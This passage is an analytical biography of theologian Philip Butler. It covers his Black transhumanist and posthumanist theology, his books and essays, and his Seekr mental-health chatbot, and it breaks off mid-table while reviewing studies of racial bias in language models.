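# Philip Butler, theologian of Black posthuman artificial intelligence: his career and work

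## Education and first essays, to 2019

Philip Butler is an American theologian who writes about race, technology and spirituality. According to his staff page, *Philip Butler*, he directs the AI Institute at Iliff School of Theology in Denver, where he is also an associate professor. His title there covers both theology and "Black posthuman artificial intelligence systems". He publishes as Philip Butler but also appears as Philip Reed-Butler, and his Iliff e-mail address uses the longer surname.

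Butler took his B.A. at Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college in Atlanta. He earned his Master of Divinity, the usual professional degree for Christian ministers, at Emory University's Candler School of Theology in the same city, and his Ph.D. at Claremont School of Theology in southern California. Iliff lists all three degrees, and Claremont confirms the doctorate in an alumni profile, *Interest in Artificial Intelligence Paves Future for CST Alumnus*. Neither school gives the dissertation's title, year or committee members. Butler has said that he wrote in it about race and technology, themes he took up again in his first book, and that he built the chatbot now known as Seekr as part of the dissertation.

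### From neuroscience to Black futures

Butler began his doctoral work with an interest in neuroscience and spirituality. In *Heaven in the Here and Now*, a 2024 interview for the magazine *Geez*, he told Mashaun D. Simon that his interest in neuroscience came from playing sports in college. According to Claremont School of Theology, his fascination with science and technology began in his childhood in Germantown, Maryland, and the doctoral programme let him return to it.

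The question behind Butler's later work, what the world would look like in 80 years, came from a cinema preview for a documentary about science fiction and its influence on the future. He had no idea of the answer, but he knew that he "wanted to be a part of it", he told Haley Griese in *An Interview with Dr. Philip Butler* in 2022. Two years later he told Simon nearly the same story, but said he had wanted to have something to say about that future.

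The news changed Butler's research plans. In both interviews he names Black Americans whose deaths, or the trials that followed, occurred during his coursework. George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer, shot and killed 17-year-old Trayvon Martin in Florida in 2012, and a jury acquitted him the next year. Freddie Gray died in 2015 of injuries he suffered in Baltimore police custody. Sandra Bland died in a Texas jail cell the same year, three days after a traffic stop. Officials ruled her death a suicide, but Butler calls it a murder. These events are the best available evidence of when he was a doctoral student, and they place his coursework at roughly 2013 to 2015.

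Butler told Griese that he had to ask what his research would do for the people at home who cared about him and claimed him as theirs. If he disliked the reality he lived in, he would have to be deliberate about making another. He told Claremont School of Theology that the present "isn't it for us" and that technology will be among the strongest influences on what comes next, so AI might be a way for Black people across the globe to gain social and political power.

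All of this is Butler's own account, given years later to friendly interviewers, and the versions agree well. A sceptic would question the last step, since a technology can be enormously influential and still leave power with whoever already has it. Butler has answered, both then and since, that Black people need to make the technology as well as use it.

### The terms he works with

Black liberation theology starts from Black people's experience of oppression and asks what would free them. The American theologian James Cone first set it out systematically around 1970. Its central claim is that God sides with the oppressed. Theologians call this God's "preferential option" for the poor or for Black people.

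Butler belongs to the tradition of liberation theology with a large reservation. He told Simon that when he works as a theologian, he is probably a liberationist. But during his coursework it did not seem to matter whether God cared, because even if God did, God would do nothing about it. By 2024 he was calling himself a physicalist, someone who holds that only the physical world exists, and saying that anyone who wants heaven will have to find it here. He still shares liberation theology's goal, but he thinks Black people have to achieve it themselves rather than rely on God, and that technology is one tool they can use.

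Transhumanism usually means a movement to overcome human limits, such as ageing, by technical means. Butler defines it much more broadly. He shortened a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describing transhumanism to Griese as any augmentation of intellectual, psychological and physical capabilities, and added that some people would include spiritual ones. According to the abstract of Butler's first book, *Black Transhuman Liberation Theology* (2021), any use of technology for such a purpose makes a person transhuman.

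Butler's example is his grandmother, who died in 2018. A pacemaker helped keep her alive for ten years, so Butler says she was transhuman without knowing it. Many ethicists would object that a pacemaker is therapy, because it restores a lost heart rhythm and gives the patient no new power, whereas transhumanists are mostly interested in new powers. Butler's definition does not make that distinction, so it includes almost anyone who has worn glasses.

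Butler seems willing to accept that drawback because the wider definition changes what counts as technology. He told Griese that people who think only of smartphones and smart televisions overlook the pacemaker, rice growing and other agriculture, and he connected the point with race. If farming counts, then technological innovation has been going on everywhere for centuries, and Black people are not latecomers to it.

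Butler does not support the transhumanist movement. He regards it as a direct extension of the Enlightenment that places progress above everything, with no concern for whoever gets left behind. He thinks it therefore helps to justify and sustain racial hierarchy and colonial harm.

Posthumanism is nearly the reverse of transhumanism, despite the similar name. Transhumanists want to improve the human being, while posthumanists doubt that "the human" should be at the centre of thought. For Butler, "the human" here means the white man Enlightenment humanists had in mind. Once that figure leaves the centre, people become one part of a larger ecosystem, and Butler counts animal rights and the sustainability movement among the results. His own programme uses transhumanist means on a foundation he calls Black posthumanism, which he set out in the introduction to his first book.

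Simon introduces Butler's work as Afrofuturism, and Butler does not dispute the label. Afrofuturists imagine possible futures from a Black and African-centred point of view. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026), a study of a storytelling programme for Black girls, describes the movement as a creative response to the trauma of racism and colonialism. Its example is the film *Black Panther*, which uses the fictional country of Wakanda to imagine what Africa would be like if nobody had colonised it. Afrofuturism is found mostly in novels, films, music and art, but Butler uses its freedom to invent in academic prose.

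### Black bodies and the cyborg

By the end of 2019 Butler was at Loyola Marymount University, a Catholic university in Los Angeles. His essay *The Black Posthuman Transformer*, published in the *Journal of Futures Studies* in 2019, lists that affiliation and a university e-mail address under the name Reed-Butler. An undated listing on podcast.show describes him as a professor there who specialises in transhumanism, technology and neuroscience. Americans use "professor" for most teaching ranks, so the listing does not establish his rank, and neither source gives dates for the post.

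The year before, he had published "Making Enhancement Equitable" in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. Human enhancement is the use of medicine or technology to improve people beyond treating illness. Judging by its subtitle, the paper offers a racial analysis of the term "human animal" and discusses the inclusion of Black bodies in enhancement. This problem comes before the usual question of fairness, which is who will be able to afford enhancement.

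Posthumanists like to call people animals to remind them that they are one species among many. Butler summarised the idea for Griese: every organism on Earth is a kind of animal and ought to recognise its place in nature. This may be a useful lesson in modesty for a white reader. But Enlightenment writers had already conflated Black people with animals, which many scholars have criticised, according to Critical Posthumanism's *animality and blackness* (2020). Someone whose ancestors had to fight for recognition as human may hear the new phrase as the old insult. This is probably why Butler's title joins posthumanist vocabulary to the question of access, since a theory of enhancement that begins by calling everybody an animal is harder for some people to accept than for others.

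The 2018 paper also touched on the cyborg, a being that is part organism and part machine. Butler cites the paper in *The Black Posthuman Transformer* when he says that writers have presented the cyborg as a beautiful symbol of compartments, progress and futuristic bodies. In the rest of the four-page essay, he tries to replace the cyborg with something better.

Butler begins with how others have used the cyborg. Donna Haraway, whose "A Cyborg Manifesto" made the figure famous in feminist theory, used it to disrupt the paired categories by which Western culture ranks people. The critic Tiffany Barber saw in *Non je ne regrette rien*, a work by the Kenyan-born artist Wangechi Mutu, a broken Black female identity that a woman has to piece together deliberately and can gain strength from rebuilding. Marilou de Haan considers a body more of a cyborg with each human part it discards, replaces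 or augments. Butler takes from all three the idea that nothing is purely human. He credits the cyborg for this because it has helped oppressed people reclaim their own complexity.

Butler objects that the cyborg is still made of separate parts. Saying that the line between flesh and machine is blurred still assumes that they are two things sitting side by side. This picture can show how a part is joined to its neighbour, but it misses the connections between parts that seem unrelated. He finds the image of a fractured self no better, since nobody is completely fractured all the time. Fractures differ in weight, and different parts of a person come forward at different moments. He blames this habit of division on European humanism, which in his account isolates and classifies what is deeply entangled, then overlooks or erases whatever does not fit.

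His grandmother's pacemaker would illustrate the point, though he does not use it in the essay. It is a sealed device, distinct from the heart it regulates, and a surgeon can remove it.

This criticism of Haraway is rather thin. She also wrote against tidy categories, and her defenders could fairly answer that entanglement was always her subject. Butler needs a case that his own figure describes accurately and the cyborg does not. He comes closest with Mutu's work, which he says one could reinterpret as a snapshot of the new figure, but he does not reinterpret it himself.

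The new figure is the Black posthuman transformer, a being that has merged so completely with technology, down to its cells, that nobody could tell where the machine starts. Butler calls such a body "technorganic". Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, would run through its epithelial cells, which line the skin and organs. Its white blood cells would be microscopic robots that it could reprogram at will. An ordinary finger could turn into a machine gun, and a sneeze could release a tiny drone in every droplet. It could change gender and keep augmenting itself without limit.

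Butler calls the transformer a speculative device and a metaphor. He describes no method for putting graphene into living cells or for powering a robot the size of a blood cell, and he reports no experiment. He does draw on physics, moving from the indeterminate behaviour of subatomic particles to a "vital energy of intentional variability" that he says underlies existence and powers the transformer. Quantum indeterminacy involves no intention and supplies no such energy, so the passage works only as an image of a being at ease with uncertainty.

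Butler's science fiction contains a claim about people that does not depend on nanobots. He describes the transformer as autopoietic, a term from biology for a system that continually produces and maintains itself. It depends on an internal environment and an external one, and his lists of what belongs to each overlap heavily, with biology, culture, identity and technology on both. This overlap is his alternative to sorting such things into separate compartments. A Black person's culture or biology is both inside that person and part of the surroundings, so any account that places it in only one category will be wrong. Butler's account still needs a boundary, though, because an internal environment has to be internal to something.

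The transformer's purpose is also freedom for those who resemble it. It is a spiritual being, but it rejects any idea that requires it to suspend disbelief, and it does not regard humans as the privileged children of a deity. This is why the essay is subtitled "A Secularized Technorganic". Butler also quotes Francis Fukuyama, who asks in *Our Posthuman Future* why we should not simply accept "our destiny as creatures who modify ourselves". Fukuyama raises the question as a challenge to his own argument for limits on biotechnology, while Butler's transformer takes it as an invitation.

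Butler ends by asking what would have to change for the transformer to exist, and nearly all the changes he names are social. Money would come first, perhaps through the usual capitalist routes, but neither loans nor venture capital would be enough. Black people would have to adopt enhancement as a common goal, and they would need more technology education, more entrepreneurship, suitable governance and a different attitude to enhancement. They might also need a shared culture modeled on Wakanda, though without its borders and isolation. His reason is that he doubts anyone would leave Black people alone to do the work. He says less about how anyone would govern people whose fingers turn into guns.

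People would also have to stop thinking of technology and nature as separate. Wearable devices would not be enough, because they stay outside the body. Butler applies this standard even to Shuri, the Wakandan princess and engineer in *Black Panther*, whose laboratory he treats as an extension of her mind. He classes her as "pre-cyborg", and she would count as a step towards the transformer only once she used her inventions to fuse technology with living cells.

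## The first book and the appointment at Iliff, 2019 to 2022

Butler's essay on the transformer came out in December 2019, the same month as his first book, *Black Transhuman Liberation Theology: Technology and Spirituality*. Bloomsbury issued the paperback in June 2021, so some catalogues date the book to 2021.

He was also changing jobs. According to Claremont School of Theology, he began teaching at Iliff in the winter quarter of 2020 with an introductory theology course. An undated announcement, Iliff School of Theology's *New Faculty Members*, gives 1 June as the day he joined as a "term assistant professor", which usually means a fixed-term appointment. The year must be 2020 or later, since the announcement mentions that he had spoken at a 2020 conference. Both dates could be right if he taught a course before the appointment began, though neither school says that he did.

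The rest of his title, "Theology and Black Posthuman Artificial Intelligence Systems", does not name an established discipline. Iliff hired him to teach both degree students and the public, and to work with its AI Institute, which the Henry Luce Foundation funds. The announcement lists his interests as theology, spiritual formation, neuroscience and spirituality, Black studies, ethics and technology. It does not mention computer science, so the title seems to describe a theologian who thinks about AI from a Black posthumanist position.

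His favourite course, Still Black Posthuman, later gave its name to his second monograph. He told Claremont School of Theology that he uses it to explore his current research, to push students to "further decenter whiteness", and to invite them to betray whiteness or their closeness to it. He likes unplanned exchanges in class, which he calls "stochastic creativity", and tries to leave students with a lifelong question, as the one about the next 80 years has been for him. *Artificial Intelligence, Theology and Teaching*, a Wabash Center podcast episode with Butler, covers the same idea of questions that disrupt reality.

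### Giving up "human"

Butler opens the first chapter of the book by writing, "Black folks are not human. We never have been." He says he is echoing Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism. He means that "human" was never a neutral label, because Europeans defined it around themselves, and anyone who argues about who qualifies has already accepted their standard. He does not mean that Black people are a separate species or deserve less. This critique of the label is the central argument of Black posthumanism, and Black transhumanism is the programme he builds on it.

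Butler treats the word "human" as a technology. He defines technology unusually broadly, as any system that can manifest itself in the natural world, with or without human intervention, which includes language and bodies. He compares language to a prosthesis. In his account, Black people can put on and take off different versions of it, as they do when they switch dialects depending on whom they are with, but they can only partly take off "human" because they are so invested in the society that uses it.

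He concedes to his critics that the word carries legal rights, but replies that in America those rights "evaporate in disparate proportions when the recipient is Black". He also concedes that the rest of his vocabulary is European too. He says that a full liberation from European language is more than he can attempt in the book, and he drops this one word because of how it limits Black people's thinking about themselves.

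Butler rejects widening the category of the human until it includes everyone, which is roughly what Fanon wanted when he called for a "new man". He thinks Fanon had already shown why this would fail. In Fanon's account, Black people want to be white while white people labour to become human, so assimilation never ends. Butler objects that a new human is still a human, and that using the word preserves the old standard. He concludes that white people are not human either and merely benefit from the label.

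The word's racist history does not establish this conclusion by itself. "Citizen" has a similar history. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens, and the Fourteenth Amendment reversed the ruling in 1868. Black Americans then fought for a century to make that citizenship real, and most never decided they would be better off without the word. "Black" is an even more awkward case for Butler, because he keeps the word even though Europeans also used it to rank people.

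So Butler also needs the premise that appeals to a shared humanity do not work. He writes that the term has not produced "any concrete manifestation of Black liberation", which seems too strong. In 1968 striking Black sanitation workers in Memphis carried signs that read "I AM A MAN", and they won union recognition and a pay rise. Butler could call this a concession and reserve "liberation" for something larger, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against his claim.

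Judging from the same chapter, Butler would probably answer that Black Americans could remake "Black" because they took control of the word, whereas "human" has stayed out of reach "due to our lack of control of the term". This argument has some merit, but the courts and police forces that fail to protect Black humans would also decide how to treat Black transhumans, and a new name gives them no reason to behave better. Butler's prosthesis metaphor suggests a compromise in which Black people use "human" in court, where it is useful, and set it aside when imagining how to live. He might well reject this, because he also says that Black people who insist on the word's protection reinforce the hierarchy inside it.

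Other scholars disagree about the same question. Franklin (2023), in *Blackness at the End of the World*, agrees that "the human" cannot account for Black life under antiblackness, and argues that freedom and citizenship cannot either. Lee, in *African Studies Keyword Human*, keeps the question of the human open and looks for answers in the experience and thought of the African continent. Lee's approach is a problem for Butler's argument from control, because if Africans have their own accounts of what a human is, Europeans do not control the concept and nobody has to wait for them to widen it.

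Butler replaces "human" with "transhuman", which still contains the word he wants to avoid. He admits this is odd and calls the term a placeholder. He finds it useful because a transhuman is always becoming something else, so the term does not define in advance what Black people are.

### What is wrong with transhumanism

Butler takes the name from a movement he distrusts. Jacob Boss, then a doctoral candidate in religious studies at Indiana University Bloomington, reviewed the book for *Reading Religion* in February 2021. Boss finds four linked objections to mainstream transhumanism in it:

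- Its supporters speak for all people as if they were in the same position.
- They expect a technological utopia to wipe out race and racism.
- Their ideas have roots in racist science and philosophy.
- They do not engage with African innovation.

On the first objection, Butler points to "human biodiversity", which he says is the transhumanist term for racial difference. The term covers variation between bodies but leaves out history, culture and class. People outside transhumanism who believe in inborn racial differences in ability have used the same phrase for their views, which is a further reason for suspicion.

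For the third objection, he goes back to Immanuel Kant and David Hume, who urged people to outgrow immature beliefs while ranking Black people below white people. Kant wrote that Africans had no feeling "that rises above the ridiculous", and was willing to dismiss what a Black man said because of his skin color. This intellectual ancestry is a weak argument on its own, since a transhumanist today can reject Kant's views on race and still accept his advice to think for oneself. It matters more in combination with the first two objections, because if transhumanists still treat race as inconsequential, they have kept the racial bias in the ideas they inherited without noticing it.

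In a phrase that Philip Clayton, a professor at Claremont, quotes in his endorsement of the book, Butler recalls that American scientists worked out the basics of their field on Black bodies. That history gives Black people a good practical reason to ask who will test an enhancement and on whom.

### From a vital force to revolt

In his second chapter, Butler supplies some of the African thought that he finds missing. The chapter is about vitalism, which for him means belief in a force that runs through all existence and gives life to everything. Boss quotes his name for this position, "vitalistic panpsychic animism". Panpsychists think that mind is present throughout nature, and animists think that things other than people have spirit or life. Butler draws especially on Bantu and Yoruba traditions. In the Bantu philosophy that the missionary Placide Tempels described, the force is weaker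 in inanimate things than in living ones. Butler makes a large change to this by rejecting any ranking, even one with God at the top.

He uses this force to reinterpret incarnation, the Christian doctrine that God took on flesh in Jesus. The publisher's abstract of Butler's book describes incarnation as a relationship between vitality, biochemistry and genetics, which would make it a description of living bodies in general. Butler also rejects accounts of race as purely biological or purely social, and explains why his theology cannot rely on appeals for God to intervene.

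In the third chapter, Butler reviews spiritual practices that researchers have studied with brain imaging, and speculates about extending the method to Black practices of every kind, from cooking to protesting. He wants "to acknowledge rioting as a form of spirituality", and Boss reads the chapter as a bold request to treat vigils, protests and riots as contemplative acts.

Brain imaging can show that something happens in the body during a practice. In a typical study, researchers compare activity during prayer or meditation with activity at rest and call the difference a neural correlate. A riot would be very difficult to study this way, because people must lie still in a magnetic resonance scanner, and portable electrodes pick up muscle movement along with the signal from the brain.

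Better equipment would not solve the main problem. Even if protesters showed the same deep absorption as experienced meditators, a mob trying to drive a Black family out of a neighbourhood might show it too. Researchers could not tell the two crowds apart from the recordings, because the crowds differ in what they want and what they do to other people. The recordings also could not show whether a protest changed a law or stopped a beating. Butler hopes to "validate" the riot's place in the fight against oppression, and for that he needs a moral and historical argument.

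Butler would probably reply that he never meant the scan to prove so much. He says in the book that his subject is intentionality, not what causes spiritual experience. He also gave Griese a more modest account of how spirituality helps. Black people hear of one act of racial violence after another. They need to stop and mourn, but also to keep working towards freedom without breaking down, and spirituality can help them do it. Technology could show which practice is most "physically effective" for a particular person.

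This version is much easier to defend, and researchers could test it by following activists for several years to see whether those with a regular practice burn out less often or stay in the work longer. Brain data might then help explain the result. Because a movement can lose even when its members endure for a long time, the result would still be evidence only about endurance.

In the fourth chapter Butler surveys medical implants, prosthetics and devices for imaging the body, then points out how much engineering is already in everyday Black life, including in common foods and pets. Since people are already changing themselves through technology, he asks why they shouldn't choose the direction. This is the most persuasive use of his wide definition of technology, because it makes the programme look like a continuation of ordinary life. But the definition excludes very little. If a body,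 a language and a thunderstorm all qualify, telling people to embrace technology doesn't tell them what to do, and any practical guidance has to come from the word "intentional".

Butler also wants to put Black spiritualities "on the table of critique and empirical analysis". Few theologians offer to have their practices tested in a laboratory. Boss compares this with the practical dharma movement, which is also concerned with whether spiritual practices work. Butler's approach commits him to accepting bad results, including for practices that Black communities love.

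The final chapter presents his plan, "revolt spirituality". He first considers other responses to oppression: love and peace, violent insurrection, assimilation, and Afropessimism, which treats anti-Blackness as a foundation of the modern world that reform cannot remove. The three principles of his own proposal are that it should be particular to Black people, join spirituality with technology, and be pursued deliberately. Over several generations, people would accumulate positions of power and physically dismantle unjust systems, a process he calls an "upward apocalypse". He ends with a short science fiction story that shows what this might look like.

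The first half of that plan looks a lot like assimilation. People who spend 30 years rising through an institution often come to like it, and their children may see no reason to take it apart. Spirituality is presumably meant to keep the purpose alive, which may be why Butler thinks a political programme needs it. He later told Simon that people can work towards a future that only their children or grandchildren will see, and compared this to Martin Luther King's mountaintop speech. A plan that spans generations is hard to judge because its supporters can describe any setback as an early stage.

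### How reviewers received the book

Boss praised Butler for putting Blackness at the centre of a subject whose writers often overlook race, and said he looked forward to teaching the book. He recounted the argument against "human" without disputing it. He asked only that Butler address, in future work, the critics of contemplative and bodily practices who warn of physical and psychological health risks.

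Boss is asking for more than the friendly tone suggests. Some people who meditate report anxiety or a sense of unreality, and Butler wants to intensify spiritual states with technology. Iliff School of Theology says he has given presentations on brain-computer interfaces that induce spiritual experiences. Anyone building such a device would need to know who should not use it and what to do when a session goes wrong.

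The publisher selected favourable excerpts from responses to Butler's book. In them, the library review magazine *CHOICE* recommends the book for advanced undergraduates and above, and the *Journal of the Oxford Graduate Theological Society* calls it a "bold attempt". Dulcie Dixon McKenzie, who directs the Centre for Black Theology at the Queen's Foundation in Britain, says Butler pays less attention to the past than Black liberation theology usually does and more to what people could do next. *Nova Religio*, a journal of religious studies, ran a three-page review in 2022.

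### Critical Black Futures

Butler's next book, the edited collection *Critical Black Futures* (2021), focused more on the future. He asked scholars and artists to write "some critical Black futuristic shit". They contributed essays on W. E. B. Du Bois, Afrofuturist feminism, the economics of the Black Panther Party and the housing costs that push Black dancers out of San Francisco. The book also includes a section of visual art.

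In his introduction, Butler describes Critical Black Futures as a close analysis of the conditions Black people live in, combined with an effort to rethink what they take for granted. He compares it to world building, the work of giving an imaginary place a consistent geography and society. In one of his examples, scholars, students and residents imagined four versions of Leimert Park, a Black neighbourhood in Los Angeles, in 2050. One version was full of cooperatively owned gardens, and another had community policing and shared driverless vehicles.

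Butler distinguishes critical Black futures from Afrofuturism by scope. Afrofuturism has become a pan-African movement, while his contributors write mostly from the United States and do not claim to speak for all of it. He would welcome a separate Critical Black Oakland Futures or Critical Black Detroit Futures. Not everyone makes this distinction. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith, in an endorsement for *Critical Black Futures*, recommends it as a guide to "the intellectual landscape of Afrofuturism".

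One of Butler's two chapters besides the introduction is "A Black Tetratic Future". Tetration is the operation that comes after exponentiation. Multiplication repeats addition, exponentiation repeats multiplication, and tetration repeats exponentiation, which makes it the fourth in the series and explains the "Hyper-4" in his subtitle. Five twos multiplied together make 32. A tower of powers made of five twos is a number with 19,729 digits:

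$$2^{2^{2^{2^{2}}}} = 2^{65{,}536}$$

Butler imagines an era of tetration that would follow the present age of exponential change. In that era, tetratic thinking and technology would come together, and events would happen as fast as people can imagine them. He admits the era may be some way off.

This cannot be right as a forecast, because the number above is vastly larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no physical quantity could grow that way for more than a few steps. The chapter makes more sense as an attempt to picture a future that nobody could reach by extending present trends, since Butler thinks those trends leave Black people out. He accepts in the introduction that going so far ahead may make the work incomprehensible to its intended readers, and calls this "a welcome problem" because it forces them to use their imaginations. But readers also need to understand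 a proposal before they can criticize it.

In his other, more concrete chapter, Butler designs Newhampton, a fictional Black city in a future United States, by comparing Wakanda with Greenwood, the prosperous Black district of Tulsa that a white mob destroyed in 1921. Greenwood had wealth but could not defend itself, so Butler makes Newhampton "protected, isolated, and futuristic". In the transformer essay he had wanted a Wakandan culture without the isolation, but Greenwood's destruction seems to have led him to favor it. Among the questions behind the volume, he asks what it would mean for Black people to arm themselves as North Korea has, to gain diplomatic standing. North Korea is a grim model for anyone interested in liberation, though Butler raises it only as a question.

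### A theology without rescue

Nobody in these futures waits for God to intervene. Butler's reasons for this are partly moral. He told Simon in 2024 that if God watched Black people die and chose not to act, then God is not someone he would want to spend eternity with. By then he had been through a humanist phase, called himself a posthumanist, and had not belonged to a church for nearly seven years.

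Butler's physicalism shapes his view of heaven and the dead. He says the matter here is the same as the matter millions of miles away, so a heaven somewhere else would be made of the same stuff. He also says the ancestors have not left, but exist in a different form. A strict physicalist could accept this as a claim about atoms, which are reused, but it would not follow that the ancestors survive as persons.

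The vital force in Butler's first book is similarly hard to reconcile with physicalism. He is not a physicalist if the force is not physical. If it is, someone should be able to say what it does that chemistry does not, and biologists long ago stopped needing such a force to explain life. Boss was already calling the first book's theology "physicalist" in 2021, so Butler seems to have held both ideas from the start, rather than changing his mind between 2019 and 2024. Perhaps he uses "vitality" to mean what living matter does. That would remove the contradiction but leave less of the Bantu and Yoruba ideas he drew on.

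Butler explained to Simon why he calls his work theology by describing its method. At Iliff, he said, theology means asking hard questions that people are often not supposed to ask, and people whose faith demands their whole lives are owed answers. He still works on traditional subjects, including incarnation, heaven and why God permits suffering, though many believers would say that a discipline with no God to speak of has become philosophy or ethics. He also still cares what happens to churches, and suggested to Simon that they open computer labs where younger members could teach older ones.

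Butler also kept the idea of spirituality but changed what he meant by it. He told Griese that he had first defined it as a person's connection with God or with whatever lies outside the self. By 2022 he had decided that it is "anything that you do on a regular basis". He reasoned that people can profess any belief but only do what they expect to bring results, so their habits show what they actually believe.

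This is a useful test for hypocrisy, and it gives researchers something to observe, but it is too broad as a definition. Someone who works nights to pay the rent does so regularly, though the habit reflects financial need more than the person's spirit. Many people keep checking their phones long after they have stopped expecting any benefit. Butler would probably answer that these habits deserve scrutiny because they shape a life, but he could say that without calling all of them spiritual.

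He published a digital counterpart to the new definition in *The Black Scholar* in August 2022, in an issue on Black religions in the digital age. Margarita Simon Guillory, who introduced the issue, writes in the journal's *Now Available* (2022) that Butler presents "digital spirituality" as a biotechnological code, most evident in the creative ways that Black people use digital tools to cope with the mundaneness of life. The last essay in the issue, by James Padilioni Jr., treats Hoodoo, an African American tradition of spiritual practice, as a cybernetic technology that existed long before computers. That claim is compatible with Butler's first book, because his definition of technology there does not require a machine.

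## The Seekr Project, from dissertation to 2026

Butler began Seekr, a chatbot for Black mental health, in his dissertation. He told Griese in 2022 that the first version was a geolocation device meant to help people stay connected to their spiritual centre wherever they went. He then saw how easy it would be to make a bot, and made one.

The idea of a Black AI came later still. While talking with the bot, Butler noticed it sounded like him. A friend suggested it might be a Black AI, and Butler decided that it was.

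By 2022 Seekr had been running as a web application for a few years. According to Drew Theological School's *Drew Hosts Technology x People* (2022), a grant from the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave every student in one of the school's classes a subscription. One of them, Adrian Mendoza, was grateful for the chance to use it "to find liberation and discover our authentic deep selves". His praise appeared in the host's own news item, but it is one of very few public comments from Seekr users.

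Later that year people were beta testing a mobile app, and Apple kept sending it back for changes. Butler told Griese he appreciated this because it improved the product. He hoped to have the app in the Apple and Android stores within weeks.

The iPhone app did come out. Its App Store page, SPRAUTO's *Seekr bot*, lists SPRAUTO LLC as the seller and was still up in January 2026. The most recent update, version 1.6, fixed a problem with subscriptions. An Android version does not seem to have followed. The iPhone app has three ratings, all five stars, and one of its two written reviews is from someone who describes himself as family. Three ratings do not suggest a large audience, though most people never rate an app and the web version would have had its own users.

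The project continues. In *Philip Reed-Butler, Black AI and the future of healing*, Woodward (2026) introduced Butler to podcast listeners in June as someone who "is building Black AI for the inner life". The Iliff AI Institute now says that Seekr explores the connections between generative AI, mental health and "critical Black consciousness". Generative AI is a change of direction, because the 2022 version of Seekr did not generate anything.

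### A script that asks questions

Butler described the 2022 version of Seekr to Griese as a complex dialogue tree, in which someone writes the questions in advance and decides which questions follow which answers. Conversations can differ, but a regular user will notice similarities. Seekr told people in their first conversation to expect some repetition because it was meant to be a ritual.

An invented example shows how this differs from a language model. A woman writes that her manager talked over her again and she went quiet. A dialogue tree might respond with a prepared question about where in her body she feels the part of her that goes quiet. If she says her throat, it might then ask how she feels towards that part. Everyone who takes the same path reads the same words. If she adds that she is dreading her sister's birthday, and nobody wrote a branch for birthdays, the bot can only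 ask her to say more.

A language model composes each reply from patterns in its training text and the conversation so far, instead of following branches. It might suggest that the meeting and the birthday are both occasions when she expects nobody to listen, and ask if that sounds right. This could be just what she needed to hear, or a bad guess that she takes to heart. Nobody could have checked the reply beforehand, because the model composed it only after she wrote to the bot.

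The store page describes Seekr as "trained in 3 psychotherapeutic frameworks", which could mislead people who know how language models learn. Seekr is a dialogue tree, which doesn't learn from data, so "trained" must mean that its writers worked the three therapies into the script.

Seekr mainly uses Internal Family Systems (IFS), which Butler learned about at Claremont from Frank Rogers and Alane Daugherty. An IFS therapist treats the mind as having several parts. One part might keep a person busy so that another, which carries an old hurt, stays out of sight. The therapist helps the client listen to each part with curiosity instead of trying to get rid of it. Seekr can also switch to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, or to narrative psychology, which deals with the stories people tell about their lives.

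IFS suits Butler's theology quite well. He likes that it does not treat people as sick, and that it lets them notice everything inside them without holding to one rigid version of themselves. He had written in the transformer essay that different parts of a person come forward at different moments, which is close to what an IFS therapist would say. But IFS also assumes a calm core Self underneath the parts, which looks rather like the fixed, essential human being he wants to give up.

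Butler compared Seekr with Shine, another wellness app with a bot. He said Shine tells people what is going on with them and recommends something. Seekr only asks questions. He assumes that "you know everything about yourself anyway" and that you need time to listen.

That claim is too strong, because an underactive thyroid can cause low mood and nobody finds that out by introspection. He made a better argument to Griese, that putting your thoughts into the app lets you see that they are less loud and jumbled than they seemed. This could be true even if the bot understands nothing, as it can be with a diary, so it is a good reason to think a simple script might help.

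The app also awards badges for conversations, measures streaks and graphs how often a person talks to Seekr each day. This fits Butler's view that spirituality is whatever someone does regularly. Many commercial apps use the same features to keep people coming back, and a long streak could mean that the practice is working or that the person is going through a hard time.

### Butler's case for a Black chatbot

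One of his reasons is a shortage of Black therapists. According to Claremont School of Theology's profile, under 4% of mental health practitioners are Black. That is roughly right for psychologists, about 5% of whom are Black in the American Psychological Association's workforce data. But it is much too low for the whole field, because Black people make up a far larger share of the social workers and counsellors who provide a lot of American therapy.

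Butler adds that if all Black people suddenly sought therapy, there would not be enough professionals. This is surely true, but it would be true of any large group. The corrected figure still supports a better argument, that a Black client who wants a Black psychologist may have to search for a long time.

He also wants Seekr to be cheap. The download is free, and a subscription costs $4.49 a month or $39.99 a year, less than many American therapists charge for one session. Lifetime access costs $499.99, about the same as twelve and a half years of annual subscriptions. Butler hopes the app will lead more people to therapists, and does not present it as a replacement for therapy. He also wants to connect it to local healers, doulas and Black businesses.

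His remaining reason is that, in his view, whiteness is still the standard for how voice assistants talk. He told Griese that Siri and Alexa were initially white women, and that the personas their makers have since added have not changed that standard. He wants Black users to meet "someone on the other end" who knows what it is to live in a Black body.

The 2022 Seekr was Black in the way a novel or a sermon can be, because a Black man wrote its script out of his own experience and the result sounded like him. It could not be Black literally, since no chatbot has a body. A generative version would get most of its voice from the text its underlying model was trained on, so Butler would have to find another way to keep the quality that made him call Seekr a Black AI.

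There is decent evidence that ordinary software misreads Black speech. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues tested emotion-detection models on tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they measured the models against the judgement of Black annotators who speak the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few such features and in 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on tweets with many features as on those with few. It also missed joy four times as often in the tweets with many.

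The researchers also tested Latimer, a version of GPT that its makers tuned on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Its false-anger ratio was 2.6, only slightly better than 2.8. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and only three of the twelve annotators were Black speakers of the dialect, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Still, the tuning barely helped, and it is roughly what a developer of a generative Seekr might try first.

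### Depression in Black and White language

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) describe a more clinical version of the problem in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Everyone filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, as earlier research would predict, but Black participants showed no such pattern.

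The researchers then trained models to predict the questionnaire scores from the language. The numbers below are correlations between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
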